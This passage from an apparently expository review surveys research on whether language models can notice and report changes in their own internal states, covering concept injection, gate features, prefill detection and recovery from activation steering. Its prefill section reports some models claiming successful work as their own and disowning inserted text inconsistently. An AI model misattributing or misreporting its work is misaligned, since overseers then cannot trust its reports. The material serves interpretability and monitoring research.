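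The method gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, and researchers can edit a state along these directions. In one test, the model silently chose a sport and then named it. It had chosen soccer, but when the researchers swapped the "soccer" and "rugby" components and changed nothing else, it answered "Rugby".

They also tried prompts that depend on a word the model never writes, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the replacement produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

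Similar edits can change words the model hasn't written yet. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made it write "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. This is some evidence that a plan exists before the words do, which is the first half of an inner loop in Levelt's sense, but it doesn't show that the model checks the plan.

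The part of its internal state that a model can report is small. The researchers split the vector for each concept into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. But swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

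### Information that the model uses but doesn't report from

A model can also use information in its writing without relying on these reportable representations. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the J-lens directions. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

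Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. An edit that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

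A model can use one representation to write and a different one to answer questions about its writing. It could therefore misreport a line length that it is handling correctly, or give a correct report that has no influence on the text. For self-monitoring, this difference may matter more than how much of its earlier computation the model can reach.

In Sonnet 4.5, the reportable representations appear about 38% of the way up the layers and give way to representations of the upcoming token at about 92%. To carry the reportable representations from one position to another, the model relies heavily on a small number of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention in each layer. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in these middle layers that were best suited to this, the rate at which the model reported an injected thought fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random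 heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's top choice for the next token at only 5% of positions. So in this model, the reports depend on information carried across positions, and most ordinary text prediction doesn't need those heads.

Even a reportable signal may not affect the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its reply with the option it had rejected. Just after that option, the word "BUT" stood out in the J-lens. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. When the supplied words contained a factual error or gave a third person an implausible preference, it defended what it had been given 3% of the time. So a signal of conflict led to a correction in some situations but not in others.

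The J-lens is a limited way to read a model's states because it can only name concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on LessWrong, describes an attempt to use it on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. On one measure the J-lens seemed to beat its rivals in 7 of 11 layers, but only nine tokens ranked first across all the prompts, and all nine were generic filler. The post warns that a lens can score well just by predicting common tokens. This is a good reason to give more weight to the experiments in which an edit changed the model's answer than to the word lists alone, though it doesn't refute results from a far larger model.

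When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, the model's scores on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it had to answer at once. They think this is because writing the steps down meant the model didn't have to hold them internally. Writing them down may also help because of the layer rule. An intermediate result that first appears high in the network is available only to the few layers above it, but every layer can read it once the model has written it as a token.

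## Does a model notice changes in its own internal state?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that a concept left in the cache can change a model's answer, but they did not show that the model noticed a change in its internal state. Most research on that question uses concept injection, the method they adapted. Researchers add a known concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they know what they added and when, they can check the model's answer.

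### How to inject a concept and score the answer

The standard procedure comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Much of that recording has nothing to do with bread. It also reflects, for example, that someone has made a request and that a reply comes next. To remove this shared part, he ran the same prompt with 100 other words, averaged the results and subtracted the average:

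v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(w) over the 100 other words

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position. He made vectors for 50 words in this way. The injection adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

h′ = h + α · v(bread)

The injection strength, α, was 1, 2, 4 or 8. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued through the whole reply.

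Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought, and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before the concept or together with it. The order matters because a strong "bread" vector makes a model likely to write "bread" whatever the question. The model can then read the word back, see that it doesn't belong, and infer that someone injected the concept. If the model reports an unexpected thought before writing anything related to bread, it can't have inferred this from the text.

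### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4.1 did best with an injection about two-thirds of the way up the network, at a strength of 2, and succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production versions of the Claude models never claimed to notice one. With only 100 trials, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors also led it to report an injected thought, but only when they were much larger than the concept vectors, and then in 9 of 100 trials. Injections in the last layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injected thought, or report one only after naming the concept.

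Injecting the concept of bread might only make the model inclined to talk about bread, which it could easily do by claiming to detect the concept. Lindsey tested this by changing the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported a detection in 18% of 50 trials.

The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies after an injection suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept.

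In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did both tasks well above chance, so the injection hadn't replaced what they read. But the Opus models got much worse when the prompt no longer told them to answer immediately. Lindsey therefore treats the result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

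### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also tested whether a model can control its internal state when asked. He gave it a sentence unrelated to aquariums and told it to write the sentence out while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. He then measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens aligned with the "aquariums" vector.

The match was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told to avoid thinking about them, but even in the second case it was slightly above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had almost the same effect as directly telling the model to do so. In Opus 4.1, the trace of "aquariums" had faded to the normal level by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the words the model wrote.

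The prompt contains the word "aquariums" under both instructions, and attention carries traces of earlier words forward, which may explain why the concept showed up even when the model had to avoid it. The results differed between the instructions while the text stayed the same, so the instructions changed the internal state. Lindsey suggests that the model marks the topic as worth attending to, as it would if it had to write about it. None of this requires the model to check whether it is thinking about aquariums, so in Nelson and Narens's terms, the experiment shows some control but not monitoring.

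### A default "no" and what overrides it

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how a disturbance in a model's activations leads to a "yes" in its reply. They worked mainly with Gemma3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. They scored whether the model detected an injection separately from whether it named the concept. They broke the output of the part of each layer that processes each position separately into features, which are directions that tend to become active for a recognisable kind of text.

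Two groups of features explain much of the behaviour. Gate features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the model towards "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers, which are most common in the layers just above the injection, suppress the gates and become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each contributing a little to the suppression. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to general features of text such as interjections. When together they suppress the gates enough, the model can report a detection instead of defaulting to "no".

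To test this account, the researchers kept the injection but reset the strongest gate features to their normal values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates the values they take during an injection, without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the features that most strongly promoted "yes" made no real difference. Detection also varied between concepts, from 97% for trees to 0% for monuments, and the gates stayed more active for the concepts the model tended to miss.

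This ability seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Macar and colleagues compared published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, from each stage of training. The raw model and the version trained to imitate example replies both often claimed to detect a thought when there was none. These false positives fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

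They then tried several kinds of further training on the version that had learned only from example replies. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model that can't tell the difference scores zero.

| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |
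| Imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 points |

The contrast between better and worse replies therefore matters more than the preferred replies themselves. The subject of the training data mattered little, since training on any one domain produced some of the ability and leaving out any one domain didn't remove it. The researchers don't know how the contrast produces the gates.

Training can also hide the ability. Assistant models learn to refuse some requests, and a single direction in the activations largely controls whether they refuse. Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training taught models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection at a strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

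Whether this makes the model a better monitor depends on how rare the events are. If half of all trials include an injection, about 90% of the model's "yes" answers are right at these rates. If only one trial in a hundred does, about 8% are right, because false alarms from the other 99 outnumber the real detections. Monitoring ordinary writing would probably be closer to the second case.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

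Li and colleagues labelled sentences by a model's activations, which arise naturally as the model reads, so their experiments avoid artificial vectors. They borrowed the idea, called neurofeedback, from experiments on people. In such an experiment, someone might look at pictures of spiders and try to lower a displayed fear score computed from their brain activity.

Each label was based on how far a sentence's activations, averaged over its tokens, lay along a chosen direction. One direction best separated moral from immoral behaviour. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The prompt gave the model up to 256 labelled sentences.

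Llama-3.1-8B labelled new sentences more accurately as it saw more examples, and did better on components that accounted for more of the variation. It also had to move its activations towards a given label, first by writing its own sentence and then while processing a sentence someone else had chosen. Its activations moved much less when the sentence was fixed, and the effect was close to zero in the early layers. Most of the control therefore came from choosing words that produced the desired activations when the model read them back.

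The labelling task is poor evidence of self-monitoring, because its results are more simply explained by the model learning the labels from what the sentences mean. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation and found that classifiers with access only to the input matched the models' predictions. Li and colleagues don't claim that their task reveals abilities beyond in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

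The results with fixed sentences are harder to dismiss because the same words produced different activations under different instructions. However, Lindsey points out that the model may have been preparing to write something similar to the labelled examples, which would change its activations without any monitoring.

### Is it only a shift towards "yes"?

An injection might make a network more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Without an injection, the model's score for "NO" was 3.96 higher than its score for "YES". A strong injection at the lowest layer narrowed the gap by 3.19. The researchers counted any movement towards "YES" as a detection, which gave an apparent accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection narrowed the gap by 3.22 when they asked unrelated questions, such as whether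 humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost identical.

The apparent success was limited, because the remaining gap of 0.77 means that the model still favoured "NO". If "YES" and "NO" were the only possible answers, the probability of "YES" would have risen from about 2% to 32%.

A bias towards "yes" doesn't explain detection in every model. When Lindsey asked 20 unrelated questions to which the right answer was "no", injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often. The gate experiments in Gemma also count against this explanation, since removing the features that promoted "yes" didn't reduce detection. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. Both directions triggered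 detection in 23.3% of pairs. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, reversing the vector should have pushed the model towards "no".

A model can still be suggestible in a narrower way. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little general shift towards "yes" in Qwen3-235B, a very large open-weight model, so they tried questions closer to the original prompt. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it reported its own injections more often than another model's, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials with a strong injection. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so the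 effect was real, but the raw detection rate exaggerates it.

One solution is to ask a question that a bias towards "yes" can't help answer. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked the model which one. They repeated this with the injection in each of the ten places, so neither the wording nor a preference for certain numbers could explain the results. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In another task, it identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

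These results came only from injections in the lowest layers, and accuracy fell to chance when the researchers injected higher up. With an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention most towards the right sentence. Roughly layers 4 to 20 then turned this shift into an answer, while the network gradually reduced the disturbance. The failure of later injections is unsurprising, because a state can be read only from higher layers, and a late injection leaves too few of them to produce an answer.

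*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also favours this kind of task over yes-or-no questions because general differences between disturbed and normal runs are less likely to distort the results. However, asking which sentence contains the injection tells the model that there is one, so the task measures how well a model can locate a disturbance, not whether it would notice one without being told.

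### Noticing something without knowing what it is

A model might detect a change in its internal state without any information about what the change was. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by injecting 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The results varied by layer. Qwen reported an injection in at most 53.9% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

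About 75% of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial information about the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "flour" for "bread". Instead, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

Two further experiments separated detection from naming. In one, the researchers put the concept word in the model's earlier turn, in place of the usual "Ok". This improved naming much more than detection. At layer 35, for example, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. In the other, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The correct names in the standard experiment may therefore come partly from the vector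 still pushing the model towards that word as it writes.

The timing of Qwen's guesses also suggests that the model reports an anomaly first, and then either makes a default guess or is steered to the right word by the continuing injection. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. This makes the 20% success rate for Opus 4.1 harder to interpret, because that score requires a correct name as well as a detection.

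Detecting a change can still be useful even if the model can't identify it. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming rely mostly on different parts of Gemma, so poor naming doesn't mean that detection is an illusion. Some information about content does survive, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model could partly identify a concept from a list after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the leftover trace may have made one option more likely without the model recognising it as an injected concept.

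A signal without content could give a model writing the Lovelace biography a reason to check its last few sentences. The signal wouldn't identify the year of birth as the problem, so the model or an outside program would have to find that out another way.

### Can an anomaly detector count as self-monitoring?

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must not be solvable from cues in the input alone, and must require a second-order process, in which the model represents its own representations as well as the subject it is working on. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish an injected vector from a change to the input. A model that reacts the same way to an injected vector and an out-of-place word has detected something odd, but it hasn't detected whether the oddness was in its own processing.

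This criticism applies especially to injections in the lowest layers, where the vector changes a token's representation almost as soon as the network creates it. The layers above may process the changed representation much as they would a different word. Llama-3.1-8B's success at locating sentences could therefore come from the ordinary ability to spot text that stands out.

When Lederman and Mahowald put an unrelated word such as "Bread" in the model's earlier turn but injected nothing, neither model reported an injected thought. So the models do not report an injected thought in response to every strange word, but they might still confuse injections with other kinds of unusual input.

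*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) controls for the input by keeping the visible text the same and changing only where the injection occurs. The model writes nothing about its decision before it answers, so it can't infer the position from its own words. The study identifies a gate that affects whether the model reports an intervention and a router that affects which position it names. It argues that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of representing one's own state. This argument requires ruling out a direct link from the disturbance to a position label, and the effect of switching off the gate is evidence against such a link.

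This is good evidence that the reports have an internal cause and pass through intermediate steps, but it doesn't fully meet the second condition. An intermediate component could represent that something is unusual about the fourth sentence without representing that the model's own state has changed. Singh and colleagues want experiments in which first-order and second-order explanations predict different results, and keeping the text fixed isn't enough by itself to make the predictions differ.

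There is now fairly strong evidence that some models can report injected disturbances, and that a bias towards "yes" explains only some of the results. The main disagreement is about what the intermediate components represent. Lindsey had already suggested an anomaly detector as the simplest explanation for the reports, so accepting that mechanism doesn't settle whether it amounts to introspection. What the components represent also matters in practice, because a model that can't distinguish strange input from a fault in its own processing has no basis for choosing which to correct.

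### When a probe can read a change that the model can't report

Some models fail even to report that something has changed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each trial began with a question from an existing benchmark, such as a maths or programming problem. Ferrara then altered part of the model's internal computation, for example by scaling some activations or adding noise, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. Matched sham trials included the same question about changes, but nothing was altered.

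Ferrara measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the models scored 0.5007. With this many trials, he could rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points over chance.

The information was nevertheless present inside the networks. Linear probes trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes at the last layer before the answer made no errors on new examples. The test itself also worked, since a model trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

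In Qwen2.5-7B, some of the signal reached the output. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, but it expressed less confidence in that answer after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). The alteration could have lowered the stated confidence directly, without the model reading its own state, an effect Ferrara calls first-order leakage.

These results don't contradict the successes in larger models, because the models here were smaller and most of the alterations didn't represent meaningful concepts. The software also always chose the most likely token, so if an alteration raised the probability of "yes" from 2% to 30%, the answer would still be "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found changes of this kind by measuring probabilities instead of written answers. Anyone relying on these models' written answers would miss a signal that a program reading their activations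 could detect.

### From injected concepts to ordinary writing

Injection experiments show that some models can detect a change in their internal state and report it. They don't show how often models do this when nobody has interfered. An injected vector creates a state that the model never encountered in training, so, as Lindsey notes, the detection mechanism must have developed for some other purpose, and nobody yet knows what that is.

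In most of the experiments, researchers also tell the model what to look for and then ask about it. When Macar and colleagues left out the explanation and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer injections and gave more false positives. Nobody would ask the model even that question while it was writing the Lovelace biography, so to monitor its writing, it would have to notice a problem unprompted while its main task was to produce the next sentence.

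If the model learned the wrong year in training, its activations as it writes "1816" may be ordinary, with no anomaly to detect. If the sampler drew "6" by chance, any conflict in the next pass could suppress the same gates as an injected concept or involve a different mechanism, and injecting "bread" doesn't show which.

The neurofeedback experiments used activations that arose from ordinary sentences, but those sentences also revealed the answers. Injecting a concept avoids this problem because the concept doesn't appear in the text, but the resulting state is artificial. Geiping's proposal to ask a model which of its internal experts processed a token could avoid both problems, but it would test whether the model knows a technical detail, not whether it can notice a mistake. Lindsey came closer to testing whether a model notices mistakes by putting an unexpected word in its reply and asking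 whether it had meant to say it.

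## Does a model notice when its own output goes wrong?

A chat model normally writes its whole reply, but an operator can write the opening words, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there. Prefills are useful for studying self-monitoring because researchers know exactly which words the model didn't generate, and they don't have to disturb its activations. A prefill also resembles what happens when the sampler picks a word to which the model gave a low probability, and the model has to continue from it.

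### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked what word it made them think of. Instead of letting them answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as their reply and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident.

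To have grounds for that answer, a model must estimate how likely it was to say "bread" after that sentence. Lindsey describes two ways it could do this. It could ignore its earlier computation and work out afresh from the sentence what it would have said. Or it could use what Lindsey calls an intention, the prediction of the next word that the network has already computed by the start of the reply. Traces of that prediction remain in the key-value cache, so a later pass could compare it with the word that appears.

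Changing the cache without changing the text can tell these accounts apart. Lindsey injected the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, before the inserted word, and counted how often the model disowned "bread". Over 50 random pairs of sentence and word, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 disowned the word less often with the injection than without it, and Opus 4.1 sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Many of the older models showed a weaker effect. Lindsey found no similar effect when he injected the same vector after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, so a general inclination towards bread at the time of answering doesn't explain the change.

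Attention could make this kind of comparison. The query at the inserted word would represent that word, the keys at earlier positions would represent what the model was about to say, and a close match would produce a high score. Lindsey hypothesizes that some attention heads work this way. The injection worked best slightly above the middle of the network. For reports of injected thoughts, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way up, where injections had little effect on this task. The two abilities therefore probably depend on different circuits.

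The experiment is good evidence against recomputation from the words alone, because the words stayed the same, but it is weaker evidence for a stored intention. Lindsey put the vector on the sentence's tokens, so a model that went back to those tokens to recompute its answer would find "bread" there too. He checked whether the model could still repeat the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. But a model can read a sentence correctly and still associate it with bread. Lindsey treats the two accounts as ends of a spectrum, since the model could draw on anything between the raw words and a finished prediction.

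*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a similar test that uses states from real prompts instead of an injected vector. One prompt leaves the topic open, and another asks for a specific topic, such as haggis. When the model answers the open prompt freely, it correctly reports that nobody prefilled its reply. But if the experimenters replace the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the haggis prompt, the model reports a prefill, even though it wrote every word. If they instead prefill text about haggis after the open prompt, the model normally flags it, but the same swap suppresses the detection.

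This shows that the verdict depends on whether the reply fits the cached states. But those states come from a prompt that requests haggis, so they may represent what the user asked for rather than what the model planned to write. A mismatch with either could lead the model to report a prefill.

Under both accounts, the model has no record of who wrote what, because the cache is the same whoever supplied the words. It can only detect text that it was unlikely to have written. "Bread" after a sentence about a painting is very unlikely, but the wrong digit in the Lovelace biography had a probability of 20%, so it would be a much weaker sign. Comparing intention with output can catch slips like these, but not a wrong year the model learned in training.

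### How often models disown longer passages

Real errors are usually less obvious than a random word. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise whole passages that argue for something they wouldn't normally choose.

The researchers wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model made the same choice every time, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete answer in an earlier turn. In the main experiment, the tested model had written this text itself when told to argue for a given option. After the model continued from the inserted text, they asked it whether all of its earlier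 text was its own, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

When researchers inserted text that opposed Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model identified the text as not all its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they had inserted it. It never wrongly identified its own text as inserted. The detection rate was highest for inserted reasoning, where the average of its accuracy on tampered text and its accuracy on untampered text was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never detected inserted text.

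These rates depend heavily on the prompt. With the most favourable prompts, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. But warning models in advance that someone might tamper with their replies also made them label more of their own text as not theirs.

Wang and colleagues separately measured whether the model went back to its usual choice, which they call resistance. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 did so in 48.6% of trials, but in about half of those it later claimed the inserted text as its own. With an inserted opening to the answer, in 28% of trials it continued to argue for the inserted choice but then correctly said that the text wasn't all its own.

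Different cues affected detection and resistance. To change the style, the researchers had other models rephrase each passage while keeping its arguments. For Opus 4.5, this multiplied the odds of detection by about 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%. A passage that opposed the model's preference multiplied the odds by only about 1.8. For resistance, an opposing passage multiplied the odds of a return to the usual choice by between 6.5 and 32 across the eight models, while a foreign style made essentially no difference once the researchers accounted for preference. Gemini 3 Flash differed from Opus 4.5 in detecting prefills, since it responded to the preference and showed no measurable response to the style.

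A return to the usual answer is therefore poor evidence that a model noticed anything. A model that strongly favours indie games still favours them halfway through a paragraph praising blockbusters, and that preference can redirect the answer without the model checking what it has already written. Detecting that the output has gone wrong is more interesting for self-monitoring, but it depends partly on surface features that a separate reader could also learn to recognise.

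This problem was worse in realistic transcripts. In one set of programming tasks, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for disowning those messages. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

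A tighter test kept the conversation fixed and replaced only one of the assistant's turns. When the researchers asked about this directly, Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. When they only asked the models to continue, the models almost never remarked on the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. An ability that appears only when someone asks about it is of little use to a model that is partway through writing a biography. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) therefore corrupts the answer itself and records how the model reacts unprompted. It avoids asking partly because models tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions about tampering.

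Research on whether models recognise their own finished writing has also given mixed results. Lindsey reviews a study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models could to some extent tell their own text from that of people and other models, and became very good at it with training. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found no consistent recognition, because the models picked whichever answer seemed best. Even reliable recognition wouldn't show that a model had monitored its writing, since people can recognise their own prose years later without remembering how they wrote it.

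### Getting back on topic while still under pressure

Unlike a prefill, which disturbs the text once, activation steering can disturb every token as the model writes it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used steering to push models off topic and, without asking them whether anything was wrong, recorded whether they explicitly started again.

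The researchers asked the model 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate a probability. While the model answered, they strengthened a feature unrelated to the question. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each reply into attempts wherever the first model explicitly started over, and scored how well each attempt answered the question. The researchers set the strength for each feature so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

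In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while the researchers strengthened a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability properly, which raised its score from 0 to 75. The researchers were still strengthening the feature, and the new explanation included an out-of-place reference to a law of optics.

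Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. In about half of those cases (3.8% of all replies), the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, restarted successfully in less than 1% of replies. It is unclear whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

Without steering, none of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials, so phrases such as "wait, that's not right" weren't just a habit on these questions. These trials don't show how often the models would correct an ordinary mistake, because the unsteered answers averaged about 91 out of 100 and left little to correct.

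The counts also miss replies that drifted back to the question with no explicit mention of the change. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader scoring method to catch these, but dropped it after a person rated 40 of the replies. The person gave an average of 3.3 to the replies that the method had scored 8 or higher out of 10 for recovery.

Restarts were most common when steering was slightly weaker than the calibrated strength. Even weaker steering caused little drift, while much stronger steering made the text repetitive and recovery rare. The effect doesn't depend on the particular features, since vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar success rate of 3.6%.

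### Features involved in restarting

McKenzie and colleagues looked for what inside the model contributes to restarts. They shuffled ordinary, unsteered answers so that each one followed the wrong question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. Switching these off during steering reduced the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. The quality of first attempts hardly changed. Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce restarts.

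These features therefore contribute to restarting, but about three-quarters of the restarts happened without them. About half of the features were at least as active when the answer fitted the question, so they don't simply detect off-topic text. On 20 new questions, switching off either half reduced successful restarts from about 12 in 239 replies to 7 or 8. Such small counts give only a rough idea of the effect.

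On average, the features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic text before a correction as in ordinary replies. Their activity fell once the correction began, though it stayed above normal. This is consistent with a warning signal that builds up before the model writes "wait". However, the researchers found the features by comparing texts that did and didn't fit a question, without steering the model, so the activity may reflect the off-topic words and not the disturbance in the activations.

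A prompt had a much larger effect than switching off the features. When the researchers told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies. Successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8% of replies, so the model tried more often but still succeeded only about half the time. The instruction may have prompted the model to check its text, or just made phrases such as "let me start over" more likely. Researchers could test this by counting how often the same instruction leads to restarts when the answer is already on topic.

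### What sets off a restart

The restarts could have two different causes. The model might detect the disturbance in its activations, as it would have to do to report an injected thought. Or it might read and react to the off-topic text it has written, which would be the outer loop of speech monitoring.

To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the same model with the openings of replies that steering had pushed off topic, with the steering now switched off. This kept the off-topic words but removed the disturbance. If restarts depended on detecting the disturbance, they should have disappeared.

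The model restarted more often when it continued an off-topic reply without steering. It restarted 7.0% of the time when given the first 500 characters of the reply, and between 11.3% and 13.5% of the time with longer prefixes. When it answered the same questions under steering, with no prefill, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of replies. This is lower than the overall rate of 7.4% because the researchers needed long stretches of off-topic text, so they left out questions where the model had corrected itself early. About 95% of the corrections without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

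So reading the text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to hinder it. The disturbance could still help to trigger a restart in a steered reply, but restarts are more frequent with the text alone, so there is no need to assume that the model also detects the disturbance.

A restart of this kind is still self-monitoring, but it isn't introspection in Lindsey's sense, because the model gets the information by reading its own text. The delay can also be long. By the time the model had written 500 characters about body positions, a reader would have noticed the problem too.

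### What keeps the answer on topic

After a restart, the model has to answer the question while the steering still pushes it off topic. Its own corrected text could be enough to keep it on topic, since a language model tends to continue on the subject of the last few sentences. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 successful restarts. They compared the text after the restart with what the model wrote, under the same steering, after an on-topic passage of equal length from an unsteered answer. A simpler judge scored the continuations only for relevance, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

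| What the model had to continue from, under steering | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
| Its own restart | 54.5 |

The ready-made passage raised the score by about 22 points, while the natural restart raised it by about 46. Ordinary continuation from recent on-topic text therefore explains roughly half of the improvement from the restart.

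The other half might also come from the text. A sentence such as "Wait, I made a mistake" marks the earlier text as wrong for later passes, while a neutral passage about probability does not. The restart might instead activate internal mechanisms that counteract the steering, or the model might use the disturbance itself to identify what to suppress. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

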